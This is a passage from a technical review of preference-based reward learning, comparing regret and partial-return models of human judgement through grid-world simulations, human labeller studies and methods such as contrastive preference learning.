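The regret learner led at every size and did as well with 100 comparisons as the return learner did with 1,000. Knox and colleagues do not specify whether the labels used here contained errors. At each size, though, there were between 3 and 12 grids where only the return learner drove near-optimally.

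Knox and colleagues also compared the two learners' scores grid by grid with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which accounts for the size of each difference. They ran 14 tests, one for each number of comparisons with labelling errors and one for each without. The regret learner's advantage was significant at p < 0.05 in all but the two tests that used only three comparisons (12 of 14, or 86%), and at p < 0.01 in 8 (57%).

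The two learners received different answers, so this experiment measures how useful each kind of judgement would be if people gave it. A designer who could train people to judge either return or regret would have a reason to choose regret.

### Estimating regret during learning

The regret learner has the harder job. Each new guess at the reward function changes V* and Q*, and solving the task again after every small adjustment would be slow. Knox and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of six features:

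r(s, a, s') = w · φ(s, a, s')

Here φ lists what happens on the step, such as driving on a plain road or reaching the destination, and w contains the six weights that the learner has to find. For any fixed policy π, the successor features ψ^π(s, a) are the expected total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. These totals do not depend on the weights, so the learner can calculate them once and reuse them for every guess:

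Q^π(s, a) = w · ψ^π(s, a)

Suppose one stored policy reaches the destination over four brick cells and another reaches it over six plain cells. If the destination is worth 50, a brick cell −2 and a plain cell −1, the two policies are worth 42 and 44. If the learner revises the brick weight to −1.2, the first policy's value rises to 45.2. The learner estimates V* as the highest value among its stored policies, so its estimate rises from 44 to 45.2. It estimates Q* in the same way. In practice, it replaces the maximum with a weighted average that strongly favours the largest value, so that the estimate changes smoothly with the reward weights.

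To build the collection of policies, Knox and colleagues drew random weights, found the best policy for each draw, and stopped once 300 draws in a row had produced no new policy. They then removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward function, because a designer would rarely have one in advance.

The highest value in the collection can fall short of the true optimum but never exceed it. If a step improves on every stored policy, its estimated regret is negative, which true regret can never be. Training was also unstable, with the loss falling and then spiking in cycles, so Knox and colleagues kept the weights from the point where it was lowest. The regret learner took more computing time than the return learner. It still performed better, so exact values of regret might have increased its advantage.

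### What six weights can hide

Comparisons of regret cannot determine the value of any state, because potential shaping does not change regret. But a reward function with only six weights can represent very little shaping, so these experiments barely test this ambiguity.

In an undiscounted grid where shaping adds Φ(s') − Φ(s) to each step, shaping cannot change the reward weights for plain road, bonus cells or penalty cells. A vehicle that drives into the edge of the grid stays where it is, so shaping adds nothing to that step. The step earns only the plain-road reward, so the plain-road weight cannot change. When the vehicle drives from a plain cell into a bonus cell and back, the shaping terms cancel over the round trip. The way back earns only the plain-road reward, which is fixed, so the bonus weight cannot change either. The same argument applies to the penalty cells.

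As long as each kind of cell borders a plain one, Φ must have the same value in every cell where the task continues. Shaping can then only raise or lower the rewards for all the endings by the same amount, which does not affect the best route when the vehicle has to finish the task. This leaves one undetermined value. If every step had a separate reward, a grid of 150 cells could have well over a hundred, and a learner might need more comparisons or settle on a reward function that fails when the grid changes.

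By contrast, the six weights can easily express a constant shift. All the roads in these grids are plain, so raising the plain-road weight by c adds c to every step. The six weights therefore allow the ambiguity that harms the return learner while removing nearly all of the ambiguity that affects the regret learner.

In the main experiment, the return learner was partly protected from the shift because some random segments ended before their third step. Knox and colleagues padded these segments with absorbing transitions, which made the answers depend on the shift. When they repeated the experiment without segments that end early, the return learner did much worse. The regret learner's results did not noticeably change.

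### Longer segments

Knox and colleagues varied segment length from 1 to 20 steps on 30 grids. Longer segments helped the return learner, especially when the labeller never erred. Knox and colleagues measured how consistently performance rose with length using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if performance always rises with length and 0 if the two are unrelated. For the return learner, τ averaged 0.80 over the seven data sizes with perfect answers and 0.51 with noisy ones. For the regret learner, it averaged 0.25 with perfect answers, which was not significant, and 0.47 with noisy ones, although the improvement was too small to see in the plots.

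With perfect answers, the regret learner was better for segments of up to six steps. At 20 steps, the two were about equal and the return learner was sometimes slightly ahead. The theory suggests that the return learner gains more from longer segments, since the regret learner can identify the best actions from segments of any length. Perfect comparisons of single steps reveal only the order of the rewards, whereas comparisons of longer segments depend on sums of rewards, so they also give some information about the rewards' relative sizes. Longer segments are also more likely to include the end of the task, and the two models agree on complete trajectories from the same start. Knox and colleagues also note a drawback of long segments, which is that a single answer does not show which steps made the difference.

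### Random outcomes

In another set of experiments, Knox and colleagues tested the gamble from the identifiability proof on grids of 25 cells. Each grid has one safe cell, which ends the task with a reward of 50, and one to seven risky cells, which end it with an equal chance of a win or a loss. They tried four pairs of payoffs on ten grids each, with 3,000 comparisons per grid. The table gives the number of grids on which each learner performed near-optimally. The regret learner's results were the same with perfect and noisy answers.

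| Win, loss | Average payoff | Regret | Return, perfect answers | Return, noisy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000, −50 | 475 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100, −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100, −1,000 | −450 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Two of these settings are easy. With payoffs of 1 and −50, even a win is worse than the safe cell, so ranking the outcomes is enough to choose correctly. With payoffs of 100 and −1, the gamble is worth almost exactly as much as the safe cell, so either choice is nearly optimal. The other two settings require the learner to weigh a win against a loss. The return learner failed on every grid in three of the four tests that used those two settings.

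Noisy answers can in theory reveal how large the payoffs are, but only if errors occur. A win of 100 beats the safe cell by 50, and a win of 1,000 beats it by 950. Under the logistic rule with β = 1, a labeller would in practice never misjudge either gap. The return learner's success with noisy answers in the last row is therefore hard to attribute to information about the gamble itself. More likely, errors on ordinary steps changed the solution the fit converged to. Knox and colleagues do not explain the result.

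### When the learner's assumption is wrong

Knox and colleagues also swapped the answers on the 100 grids, so that each learner received the other kind of judgement. Both learners did worse than with their own kind, but the return learner did better with judgements of regret than the regret learner did with judgements of return. Knox and colleagues conclude that the regret learner may be more sensitive to departures from its assumption. This does not worry them, because people do not appear to judge by return. Their reasoning depends entirely on the evidence about people, and it would not apply if a designer's labellers did judge by return.

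The two mistakes differ because the two models can fit different sets of judgements. The return learner can reproduce any set of regret judgements by treating the optimal advantages as rewards. The regret learner can't reproduce every set of return judgements, because its model requires the best steps in different states to tie. For example, it can't fully fit the judgements of a labeller who prefers the step that reaches a destination worth 50 to an ordinary step with a reward of −1.

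The return learner could not represent the advantages accurately with the six weights in this experiment, because the advantage of a step depends on where the vehicle is, while the weights account only for the kind of cell it enters. In their follow-up paper, Knox and colleagues removed this limitation by giving the learner a table with a separate number for each action in each state.

### Using the advantage as a reward

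With such a table, unlimited regret comparisons and sufficiently varied segments, the return learner learns A*, possibly with a constant added to every entry. It then plans as if these values were rewards. If the constant is zero, this mistake does not change the optimal policies.

The same reason made γ irrelevant to single-step comparisons of regret. The best reward in every state is zero, so planning ahead adds nothing to the advantages and the best actions stay the same. This also holds when outcomes are random.

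The mistake can even speed up learning. In a grid where every step earns −1 under the true reward, the agent discovers whether a step towards the goal was better than a step away from it only after it has found the goal and worked out the values of the cells on the way. Under A*, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so the agent learns immediately which was better. Shaping the true reward with Φ = V* gives this same reward function, and Ng and colleagues singled out that choice of Φ in 1999 as particularly helpful. An agent that knows A* does not need to plan, since it can take the action with the highest A* in each state.

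### The constant comes back

A learner with limited data only estimates A*, so the highest value in each state may not be zero. This is partly because adding a constant to the whole table does not change the return model's predictions for segments of equal length. The constant does not affect an agent that picks the highest-valued action in each state, since it shifts every action's value equally, but it can change the behaviour of an agent that plans with the table as a reward function.

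The size of error that does harm depends on the loops in the task, which are segments that start and end in the same state. In an undiscounted task without randomness, the advantage of a step is r + V*(s') − V*(s). Around a loop, the values cancel, so the total advantage equals the total true reward. If every step costs 1, a loop of n steps has a total of −n. Adding c to every entry changes this to

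n(c − 1)

Once c exceeds 1, the agent can collect reward forever by looping, so it never finishes the task. The margin for error is smaller in other grids. If a bonus of 1 cancels the road's penalty, a loop through bonus cells has a total reward of zero, and any positive error makes that total positive.

A negative error makes the agent hurry to end the task. Suppose the destination gives a reward of 10, each step gives −1, and the vehicle is five steps away, so V* = 5. Entering a neighbouring cell ends the task with a penalty of 5, for a total of −6 and a regret of 11. If every entry in the table is too low by 4, the five steps to the destination add up to 5 × (−4) = −20, while entering the bad cell gives −11 − 4 = −15. The agent therefore drives into the bad cell, although the table still ranks that step as the worst one available.

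### Absorbing transitions as a remedy

Absorbing transitions fix the constant in this setting too. Suppose one segment takes an optimal last step and then waits in the terminal state for two steps, while another takes three optimal steps elsewhere. Both have zero regret, so the labeller chooses each half the time. If the table gives every optimal step the value c and every absorbing transition the value zero, the learner can reproduce this tie only if

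c + 0 + 0 = 3c

and so c = 0.

In a test on 30 grids with three-step segments, Knox and colleagues found that an agent that planned with the learned advantages did poorly when the data contained no absorbing transitions. Including these transitions improved its performance significantly, except with the smallest data sets (300 comparisons), but hardly affected an agent that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. (A figure caption attributes the improvement to this second agent, but the main text and the appendix contradict it.) The highest learned advantage in each state also moved closer to zero, especially with more data, but did not reach it.

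A designer could instead subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers in that state. On 90 small grids, planning with the adjusted table worked exactly as well as picking the highest number. Knox and colleagues advise against this because it is justified only if the labeller judges regret. If the labeller judges return, the adjustment can erase the differences between states that the agent needs for planning. With absorbing transitions, the designer doesn't have to choose between the two models. But in the published version of the paper (2024), Knox and colleagues describe them as an uncommon change to how researchers gather data, and say that an arbitrary bias towards or against ending the task remains.

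### A test of the loop explanation

Knox and colleagues then asked whether loops could predict when planning with the learned advantages would help or hurt. If some loop in the learned table has a positive total, the planning agent should avoid ending the task. If every loop has a negative total, it should always end it. The agent should therefore do worse than one that picks the highest number if this bias points the wrong way, and as well or better if it happens to point the right way. (The paper's table of predictions lists the two agents the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation and looks like a slip.)

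The test used 90 grids of 3 to 10 cells. In 60, the best policy ends the task. In the other 30, each step earns a reward of 1, so the best policy never ends the task. For each grid, Knox and colleagues varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the labeller made errors, which gave 1,080 runs in total.

The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 of these runs. In 73 of the other 75, the difference went in the predicted direction. In the remaining two, both agents were near-optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

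This evidence strongly supports the mechanism but is a weaker test of a prediction, because the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grids and the runs that confirmed it appear to use the same ones. Part of the hypothesis also follows logically, since an undiscounted agent that can collect unlimited reward from a loop has no reason to stop. It is harder to predict whether a learned table will contain a profitable loop, and Knox and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out what determines this. A designer can check for such loops only after learning, and must also know whether the task should end.

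The 93% of runs without a difference may matter more in practice. They suggest that a learner with the wrong assumption often does no worse than one that uses the advantages correctly. Knox and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why return-based methods work well, including for language models. However, the grids were tiny, and two agents have few ways to behave differently in so few cells.

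### Learning speed

Knox and colleagues tested whether learned advantages also make a helpful reward by training agents on 100 grids with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The agents learned fastest with the exact advantages as rewards, more slowly with advantages learned from 100,000 perfect comparisons, and slowest with the true reward function. All differences were significant (p < 0.00003).

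The comparison was somewhat uneven because Knox and colleagues tuned the settings of Q-learning on ten learned advantage functions that they already knew led to optimal behaviour, and did not tune them separately for the true reward function. Separate tuning might have narrowed the gap. The order of the results still agrees with the theory, since the advantages contain information about the future that the true rewards do not.

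Knox and colleagues point out in the published version that an agent that simply picked the action with the highest learned advantage outperformed all the Q-learning agents, without any trial and error. If labellers judge regret, the faster Q-learning is therefore of little benefit, because the learner could have skipped Q-learning altogether. In their slides for the paper, Knox and colleagues answer "No!" to whether learned advantages should be used as a reward, but add that doing so causes less damage than they had expected if the designer deals with the constant.

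### Beyond small grids

All these experiments depend on conditions that only a small task can provide. The simulated labeller needs the optimal advantage of every action, which a program can calculate for a grid of 150 cells but not for a conversation or a robot in a kitchen. The random segments also start in every part of the grid. In the learning-speed test, the largest possible table had 600 entries, so the learner had more than 160 comparisons for each entry it had to estimate.

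A neural network trained on video or text encounters most states once at most, so it has to generalise from similar ones, and its errors affect whole groups of similar states. Fixing the reward at zero after the task ends might do little to correct the constant in states that look nothing like an ending. Experiments on grids with a separate table entry for every action cannot show whether this happens, or whether profitable loops are more or less common when the errors come from a network.

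Large tasks pose another problem for the regret learner, which needs a collection of good policies and a list of features before it starts. Knox and colleagues suggest that the policies could come from demonstrations, or that the learner could add new ones as its estimate of the reward improves. The features could come from the last internal layer of a neural network trained on other predictions about the task, such as which action led from one state to the next. They did not test either idea. They also planned with a discount factor of 0.999, whereas deep reinforcement learning usually needs a lower one than the task calls for. A lower discount factor gives less weight to distant rewards, so the agent would be less likely to keep repeating a loop that appears to give a small positive reward, but it might also undervalue a distant destination.

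## Studies with human labellers

A simulated labeller applies whatever formula a researcher gives it, so only people's own answers can show whether people judge by return, regret or something else. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 such answers for their 2022 paper. They first taught the participants a reward function, then used it to calculate each clip's return and regret and check which of the two better matched the answers.

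### The delivery task

The task is to drive a van around a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination gives a reward of 50 and hitting a sheep gives −50, and either event ends the task. Each step gives −1 on plain road and −2 on brick. A roadblock adds another −1, and a coin adds +1. Coins stay where they are, but a coin can at best cancel the −1 for a step on plain road. The best plan from every cell is to drive to the destination.

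The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Knox and colleagues presented the rewards as dollars and told participants that the aim was to maximise the van's financial outcome. Participants practised by steering the van around small maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove twice on the map that the comparisons would use. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. They could choose either clip, call them the same or answer "can't tell", and Knox and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers.

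Knox and colleagues designed the grid so that bad driving is easy to spot but the best route is hard to work out from most cells. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people recognise good decisions.

### Pairs that separate the models

Return and regret often favour the same clip, so a random set of pairs would say little about which one people use. In a task without randomness, one clip's lead over another under the regret model is the sum of two differences:

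difference in partial return + difference in change of state value

where the change of state value is V*(end) − V*(start). The return model uses only the first of these. Suppose clip A drives three plain steps towards the destination, and clip B drives three plain steps away from it and picks up a coin on the last. A has a partial return of −3 and B has −2. But A's state value rises by 3 and B's falls by 3, so A has a regret of 0 and B has a regret of 5. With β = 1, people who judge return choose B 73% of the time, and people who judge regret choose A 99% of the time.

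To find such pairs, Knox and colleagues listed every possible three-step clip and paired each with every other, which gave nearly 30 million pairs. They sorted the pairs by the two differences and took a large share of their sample from the region where the models disagree. They also included pairs with the same start and with different starts, and pairs that did and did not end the task. This makes the data good for separating the models, but it also means the results do not show how often the choice of model would matter for clips picked at random.

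### How well each model predicts the answers

Knox and colleagues gave each model the true reward function and fitted only its scale, using nine tenths of the answers. They then measured the cross-entropy loss on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every tenth.

| Model | Average loss on unseen answers |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 |
| Return | 0.620 |
| Regret | 0.573 |
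| Weighted mixture | 0.548 |

These losses mean that the return model typically assigned a probability of 54% to the participant's actual answer, and the regret model 56%. No model could have reached a loss near zero, because every answer of "same" has a loss of at least 0.69. Over 1,812 answers, the small difference per answer between the two models gives odds of far more than a billion to one in favour of regret. These odds overstate the evidence because they treat the answers as independent, although each participant gave about 36 of them.

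A more direct test holds the difference in partial return fixed. Knox and colleagues separately examined pairs in which the first clip's partial return was exactly 1 lower than the second's and pairs in which it was exactly 2 lower. In both groups, people chose the first clip more often when its state value had improved more (rank correlations of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). The return model cannot account for this at any level of noise, because if people judged only return, the start and end states would make no difference within either group.

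The weighted mixture in the table gives separate weights to the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. Scaled so that partial return has a weight of 1, the weights that best fit the answers were −0.53, 1 and 0.94, compared with −1, 1 and 1 for regret. Participants gave the end state nearly as much weight as regret does, but the start state only about half as much. Their weights are roughly midway between those of regret and those of the expected-return score, which gives the start state no weight.

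These weights matter for what the answers can reveal. Potential shaping changes a score with these weights by

−0.47 Φ(start) + 0.06 Φ(end)

Shaping would therefore be detectable to some extent when two clips start in different states, whereas it is never detectable if people judge regret. When the clips start in the same state, the first term cancels and shaping is almost undetectable. The weights are averages from one data set without margins of error, so the small second term may be noise.

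Knox and colleagues also tried adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, and estimated its size from the data. This addition did not improve any of the models.

### Rewards learned from people's answers

The purpose of predicting answers is to learn a reward function. Knox and colleagues split the answers at random into training sets of equal size, learned a reward function from each set with each model, and used the true reward to score the resulting driving. As in the simulations, a score above 0.9 counted as near-optimal.

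| Answers per training set | Training sets | Near-optimal driving | p for the difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,812 | 1 | Both models | Not tested |
| 906 | 2 | Both models, every time | Not tested |
| 362 | 5 | Both models, every time | 0.043 |
| 181 | 10 | Both models, every time | 0.028 |
| 91 | 20 | Regret more often | 0.007 |
| 36 | 50 | Regret more often | 0.003 |
| 18 | 100 | Regret more often | 0.076 |

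With a few hundred answers, the choice of model hardly affected the driving. Both learners were close to the best possible score, though the regret learner still scored higher with all but three of the larger training sets. With fewer than a hundred answers, the regret learner succeeded more often. The p-value for five training sets must come from an approximation, because an exact two-sided test on five pairs cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. All these tests reuse the same 50 people and the same grid, so they do not measure how much the results would vary between groups of people or between tasks.

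The weighted mixture predicted the answers best, but at every training-set size the regret model led to driving at least as good as that from the mixture or the expected-return score. The mixture's better fit may not have helped because errors in its weights can offset errors in the reward.

### The second round of data

The table gives the return model a fairer chance than it had at first. After the first round of 1,437 answers, the regret learner scored 0.999. The return learner scored −12.7, far below the 0 that random driving earns. Knox and colleagues then collected a second round solely to help the return learner. (They put its size at 311 answers, but the total of 1,812 implies 375.)

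In the first round, both clips in a pair always had the same number of steps before the end of the task. The answers therefore gave no information about a constant added to the reward at every step, and the return learner could not be used to determine whether driving costs money or earns it. Some of the new pairs compared a clip that ended the task with one that did not. Others compared a clip that ended the task with a copy that started one or two steps later and spent the remaining time in the terminal state.

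If the van drives two plain steps and then reaches the destination, the clip's partial return is −1 − 1 + 50 = 48. A copy of the clip that starts one step later has a partial return of 49, and people who judge return prefer it 73% of the time. If every reward were 2 higher, the partial returns would be 54 and 53, and these people would prefer the original more often. People who judge regret call the two clips equal in both cases, since neither contains a mistake. Even these ties would help a return learner determine the constant added to every reward, as absorbing transitions did in the simulations.

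Knox and colleagues confirmed the cause by removing only the pairs with early endings from the full data set. The scores returned to exactly 0.999 and −12.7. The constant shift is therefore a practical problem with human data too, and the return learner avoided it only because the researchers had added pairs with early endings.

### Driving on new maps

Knox and colleagues also used the reward functions learned from people's answers to plan routes on 100 other maps with the same true rewards. The return and regret models did about equally well with the largest training sets, and also with 181 and 18 answers. The regret model did better at the other sizes. With 362 and 91 answers, the return model fell short of near-optimal driving about twice as often as the regret model. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2 at all seven sizes), and Knox and colleagues do not claim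 an advantage for regret in this test.

This is a weak test of transfer, because six shared weights allow little reward shaping. Actions were also deterministic on both the old and new maps, so successor redistribution could do no harm.

### Who answered, and what they had learned

The data set includes 50 of the original 143 participants. Knox and colleagues removed 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a test of the rules, and another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. The second filter should not favour either model directly, because a crash has both the lower return and the higher regret. But it removes careless labellers, which may explain why allowing for random answers made no difference.

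The rules test may have slightly favoured regret by selecting for people who look ahead. Two of its seven questions asked whether driving into a roadblock or onto brick is ever a good choice, and the correct answer to both was yes. People who think only about immediate costs are more likely to say no. They could still pass by answering every other question correctly, so the effect is probably small.

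The lessons may have mattered more. Participants knew the exact value of everything on the map, had been told to maximise profit and had driven the same streets themselves. This makes it easier to see what a position is worth, which is what judging regret requires. In ordinary use, the designer does not know the reward function and so cannot teach it. The study therefore shows how people turn a known goal into choices between clips in one small, deterministic task. It does not show how someone would judge an unfamiliar robot, and it cannot separate regret from change in expected return, because the two are equal when outcomes are certain.

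### Changing how people judge

If a preference model does not match how people judge trajectories, a designer can look for a better model or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried the second approach by showing participants the score that a model uses, training them to judge by it, or changing only the wording of the question. The April 2026 revision of their paper treats change in expected return as a third model alongside return and regret.

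The table gives the share of answers that match the error-free version of each model. "Better" in the last column means that a learner using that model reached near-optimal driving more often than it did with the control group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged this from their plots.

| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Match in control group | Match after change | Learned reward |
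|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the score | Return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Show the score | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train | Return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% | Poor |
| Train | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train, then switch task | Return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Train, then switch task | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
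| Reword the question | Return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Reword the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Reword, random outcomes | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Reword, random outcomes | Regret | 10 / 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

The first control group may not be independent evidence, because its data look like those of the 2022 study, with 42 people in one round, 8 in another, and 375 pairs in the second round. The later control groups were new people from Prolific, another site for paid studies. While they practised, they had seen a running "score so far", which is the partial return, but no figure for regret. When asked which path they preferred on maps without random outcomes, they still matched regret in 69% to 73% of their answers and return in 54% to 60%. On the map with random outcomes, they matched regret in 66% of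 their answers.

Showing participants the partial return of each clip, or its regret under the name "opportunity cost", made their preferences fit the corresponding model much more closely, although nobody told them to use the number. A designer could not do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward function that the comparisons are supposed to reveal. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the groups judged different mixtures of pairs. Pairs with an early ending made up 46% of the data in the return group and 41% in the regret group, but only 21% in the control group. Early endings particularly help the algorithm that learns rewards by assuming people judge return.

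Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained one group to calculate the "score so far" and another the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus the value of the end state. Each group practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on 12 of them, and then compared clips on the delivery map. Each group's preferences moved towards the model it had learned. The final question also changed, asking directly which path had the higher score of the kind taught, so the effect can't be attributed to training alone.

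People found the regret rule more sensible than the return rule. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on regret gave their rule an average of 6.3, and those trained on return gave theirs 4.2.

Training is useful only if it carries over to a task whose reward the designer does not know. In a follow-up, participants trained on the delivery map and then judged clips of a spaceship flying to Earth, with different rewards. Those trained on return matched it far more often than the control group did, but those trained on regret showed no such gain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that calculating regret had tired them out. These participants reported more trouble focusing, though their average rating was only 2.4 on a scale from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that the control group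 already matched regret 73% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

**Rewording the question.** The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path "has better immediate outcomes" raised the match with return by about ten percentage points. Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" had no significant effect on the match with regret, which was slightly lower than in the control group. (The paper's summary table marks this as a small gain, which contradicts the percentages in its appendix.)

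Each group's answers moved mainly towards its own target model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that if the changes had simply helped people understand the rewards, each group would have matched both models more closely. The small number of participants is a more serious problem than this alternative explanation. The significance tests count individual answers, about 50 from each participant, but each group in the training and question experiments had only nine or ten people. Two or three people who followed an instruction especially closely could account for much of an effect.

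### Judging decisions when luck intervenes

The last experiment added tunnels with random exits to the delivery map. Entering a tunnel is a good gamble far from the destination but a bad one close to it, so ranking clips by regret can give a different order from ranking them by change in expected return.

The control group's answers did not clearly favour either model. Change in expected return matched 67.8% of them and regret matched 65.9%. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues hoped that asking which path people would "prefer to start with" would direct attention to where the van ended up. This wording did not significantly increase the match with change in expected return, and instead made the answers significantly more probable under the regret model. Asking about better decision-making did not significantly move people towards regret. Small changes of wording can evidently affect answers, but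 the researchers could not predict the direction.

### Judgements outside these models

Both studies consider only scores built from the rewards in a clip and the values of its start and end states. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention another proposal, that people add up weighted rewards that depend on what happened earlier in the clip. Someone might forgive a detour that follows a near miss, but not the same detour on an empty road. Neither study tests such a score, and three-step clips would contain little history to affect it.

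People may also answer strategically. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it behaviour they considered right. Such a labeller chooses the clip that seems to teach the better lesson, which may have neither the higher return nor the lower regret.

### Choosing a question and its ambiguity

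If the wording of a question can change what people judge, it can also change which parts of the reward function their comparisons leave undetermined. Asking about good decisions would ideally leave only the ambiguities of regret, which a designer who needs good behaviour in the present environment could accept. A designer who expects the environment to change would have reason to ask about immediate outcomes but, with clips of equal length, might need another way to determine the constant that can be added to every reward.

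Change in expected return would give the designer a third option. For a single step, its score is

r(s, a, s') + γV*(s') − V*(s)

Shaping does not change this score, because the change in the reward and the changes in the two state values cancel. Redistribution does change it, because the score includes the reward of the outcome that occurred. The scores also cannot all be shifted by a constant, because the score of an optimal action must average zero over its possible outcomes. If people err according to the logistic rule with a known β, comparisons of single steps therefore determine the reward of every possible transition up to shaping. This makes the score a better basis than regret for an environment where the probabilities of outcomes have changed, although people must make enough errors to reveal the size of large differences in score.

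So far, rewording has given designers only weak control over whether people judge return or regret. People lean towards regret without any prompting, so the interventions have most effect when they shift people towards return. Even with the question about immediate outcomes, about a third of the answers did not match return. A learner that treats all of these answers as judgements of return would still fit the wrong model to some of its data.

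The designer also has to choose pairs of clips that suit the question labellers are asked. The participants trained on return followed their instructions well, but the return learner still did poorly with their answers. Most of their clips came from random driving, and few showed the van reaching the destination early. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons, labelled by the return model, between a clip in which the van reached the destination in fewer than three steps and one in which it was still under way. The return learner then reached near-optimal driving more often at every training-set size. For the regret model, it helps to start both clips in the same state, because people in the 2022 study gave the start state only half the weight that regret requires, and a shared start removes it from the comparison.

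A designer could also measure how labellers judge before collecting answers on the real task. Using the 2022 study's procedure, the designer would teach them a small task with a known reward and fit the weights to their choices. This is useful only if people judge the real task the same way. The control groups provide limited evidence that they might. Regret matched about 70% of answers about the delivery van when outcomes were certain and 73% of answers about the spaceship, but both tasks were small grids with rewards that participants had just learned.

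## Training robots and language models from comparisons

The regret learner in the grid experiments needed a list of features and a set of good policies before it could start. Few designers of robot arms or language models could supply these. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem by fitting a policy directly to people's comparisons, without a reward function. A popular way of training language models is a special case of this method, although its inventors derived it from the return model.

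### A policy in place of a reward

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) assumes that people judge by the entropy-regularised advantage. With α as the weight on the bonus for random actions, this advantage is a scaled log-probability of the optimal policy π*:

A(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The learner puts its own policy π in place of π* and scores a segment as

f(σ) = α log π(a₀ | s₀) + γα log π(a₁ | s₁) + …

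For each comparison in which the person preferred σ⁺ to σ⁻, the loss is

−log logistic(f(σ⁺) − f(σ⁻))

Minimising the loss doesn't require a reward function, a value function or trial and error. Suppose a state offers only two actions, α = 1, and people prefer the first action 88% of the time. The fitted policy then also takes the first action 88% of the time.

Unlike the return learner, this learner can't add a constant to every score, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to one. Hejna and colleagues prove that it recovers the optimal policy from unlimited comparisons if people judge as assumed, and that, with any amount of data, the fitted scores are the optimal advantages of some reward function. Even an untrained policy satisfies the second guarantee, because any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for the reward α log π(a | s).

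Using log-probabilities also slightly changes the model of the person. Suppose one state offers two equally good actions and another offers only one action. Nobody can make a mistake in either state, so the original regret model predicts a tie between a step from each. The regularised scores are −0.69α and 0, so the regularised model predicts that people prefer the forced move two-thirds of the time when α = 1 and 52% of the time when α = 0.1.

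When data are limited, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some favour actions that never appear in the data. Hejna and colleagues discourage this by multiplying the rejected segment's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose α = 1 and the log-probabilities sum to −4 for the preferred segment and −6 for the rejected one. Raising both totals by 2 leaves the original loss unchanged. With λ = 0.5, the same change raises the difference in scores from −1 to 0, which lowers the loss, so training favours policies that give recorded actions higher probability. The proof about unlimited data does not cover this altered loss.

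### Robot arms and simulated judges

Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm opens drawers, presses buttons and so on. For each task they trained a policy to succeed about half the time, recorded 2,500 attempts and sampled 64-step segments from them. A program then compared segments using estimates of regret from a second agent, which always succeeded. The dense data sets include a comparison of every pair of segments, while the sparse ones include one comparison for every two segments.

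CPL was compared mainly with P-IQL, which learns a reward function under the return model and then trains a policy on it. Because the labels reflected regret, P-IQL was treating an approximation of the optimal advantage as a reward function, a mistake that had done little harm in the grids. When the methods were given exact object positions and sparse comparisons, CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. When they were given only camera images, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one if comparisons were dense, but the two were about equal on most tasks if comparisons were sparse. Training from images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 hours for P-IQL, which had more than four times as many parameters.

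Hejna and colleagues also used four data sets of simulated walking and hopping robots, each with 100 or 500 human comparisons. They trained a model to predict the human choices, then used it to label many more pairs. CPL scored higher than P-IQL on three data sets and much lower on the fourth (48.3 against 71.6). Hejna and colleagues suggest that the human labels in the fourth may not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance. But CPL and P-IQL also differ in how they train a policy, so these scores are not good evidence about how people judge.

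### The policy behind each clip

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, argue that CPL gets regret wrong. The optimal advantage of an action assumes that the agent plays perfectly afterwards. Their method, PPL, instead scores an action by

Q^μ(s, a) − V*(s)

where μ is the policy that produced the clip. This score is lower if μ is likely to make mistakes later. Cho and colleagues call its negative "regret". To avoid confusion with the regret model, the name here is policy-labelled regret.

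Q* provably exceeds Q^μ by α times a discounted sum of Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. These measure how much μ's choices differ from the optimal policy's in the states that μ goes on to visit. A learner that knows μ can therefore calculate the score from its own policy, again without a reward function.

The argument concerns data from policies of mixed quality. A good action can lead to a poor result because the policy that took it made mistakes afterwards. If the learner does not know which policy produced which clip, it may attribute those mistakes to bad luck and misjudge the action.

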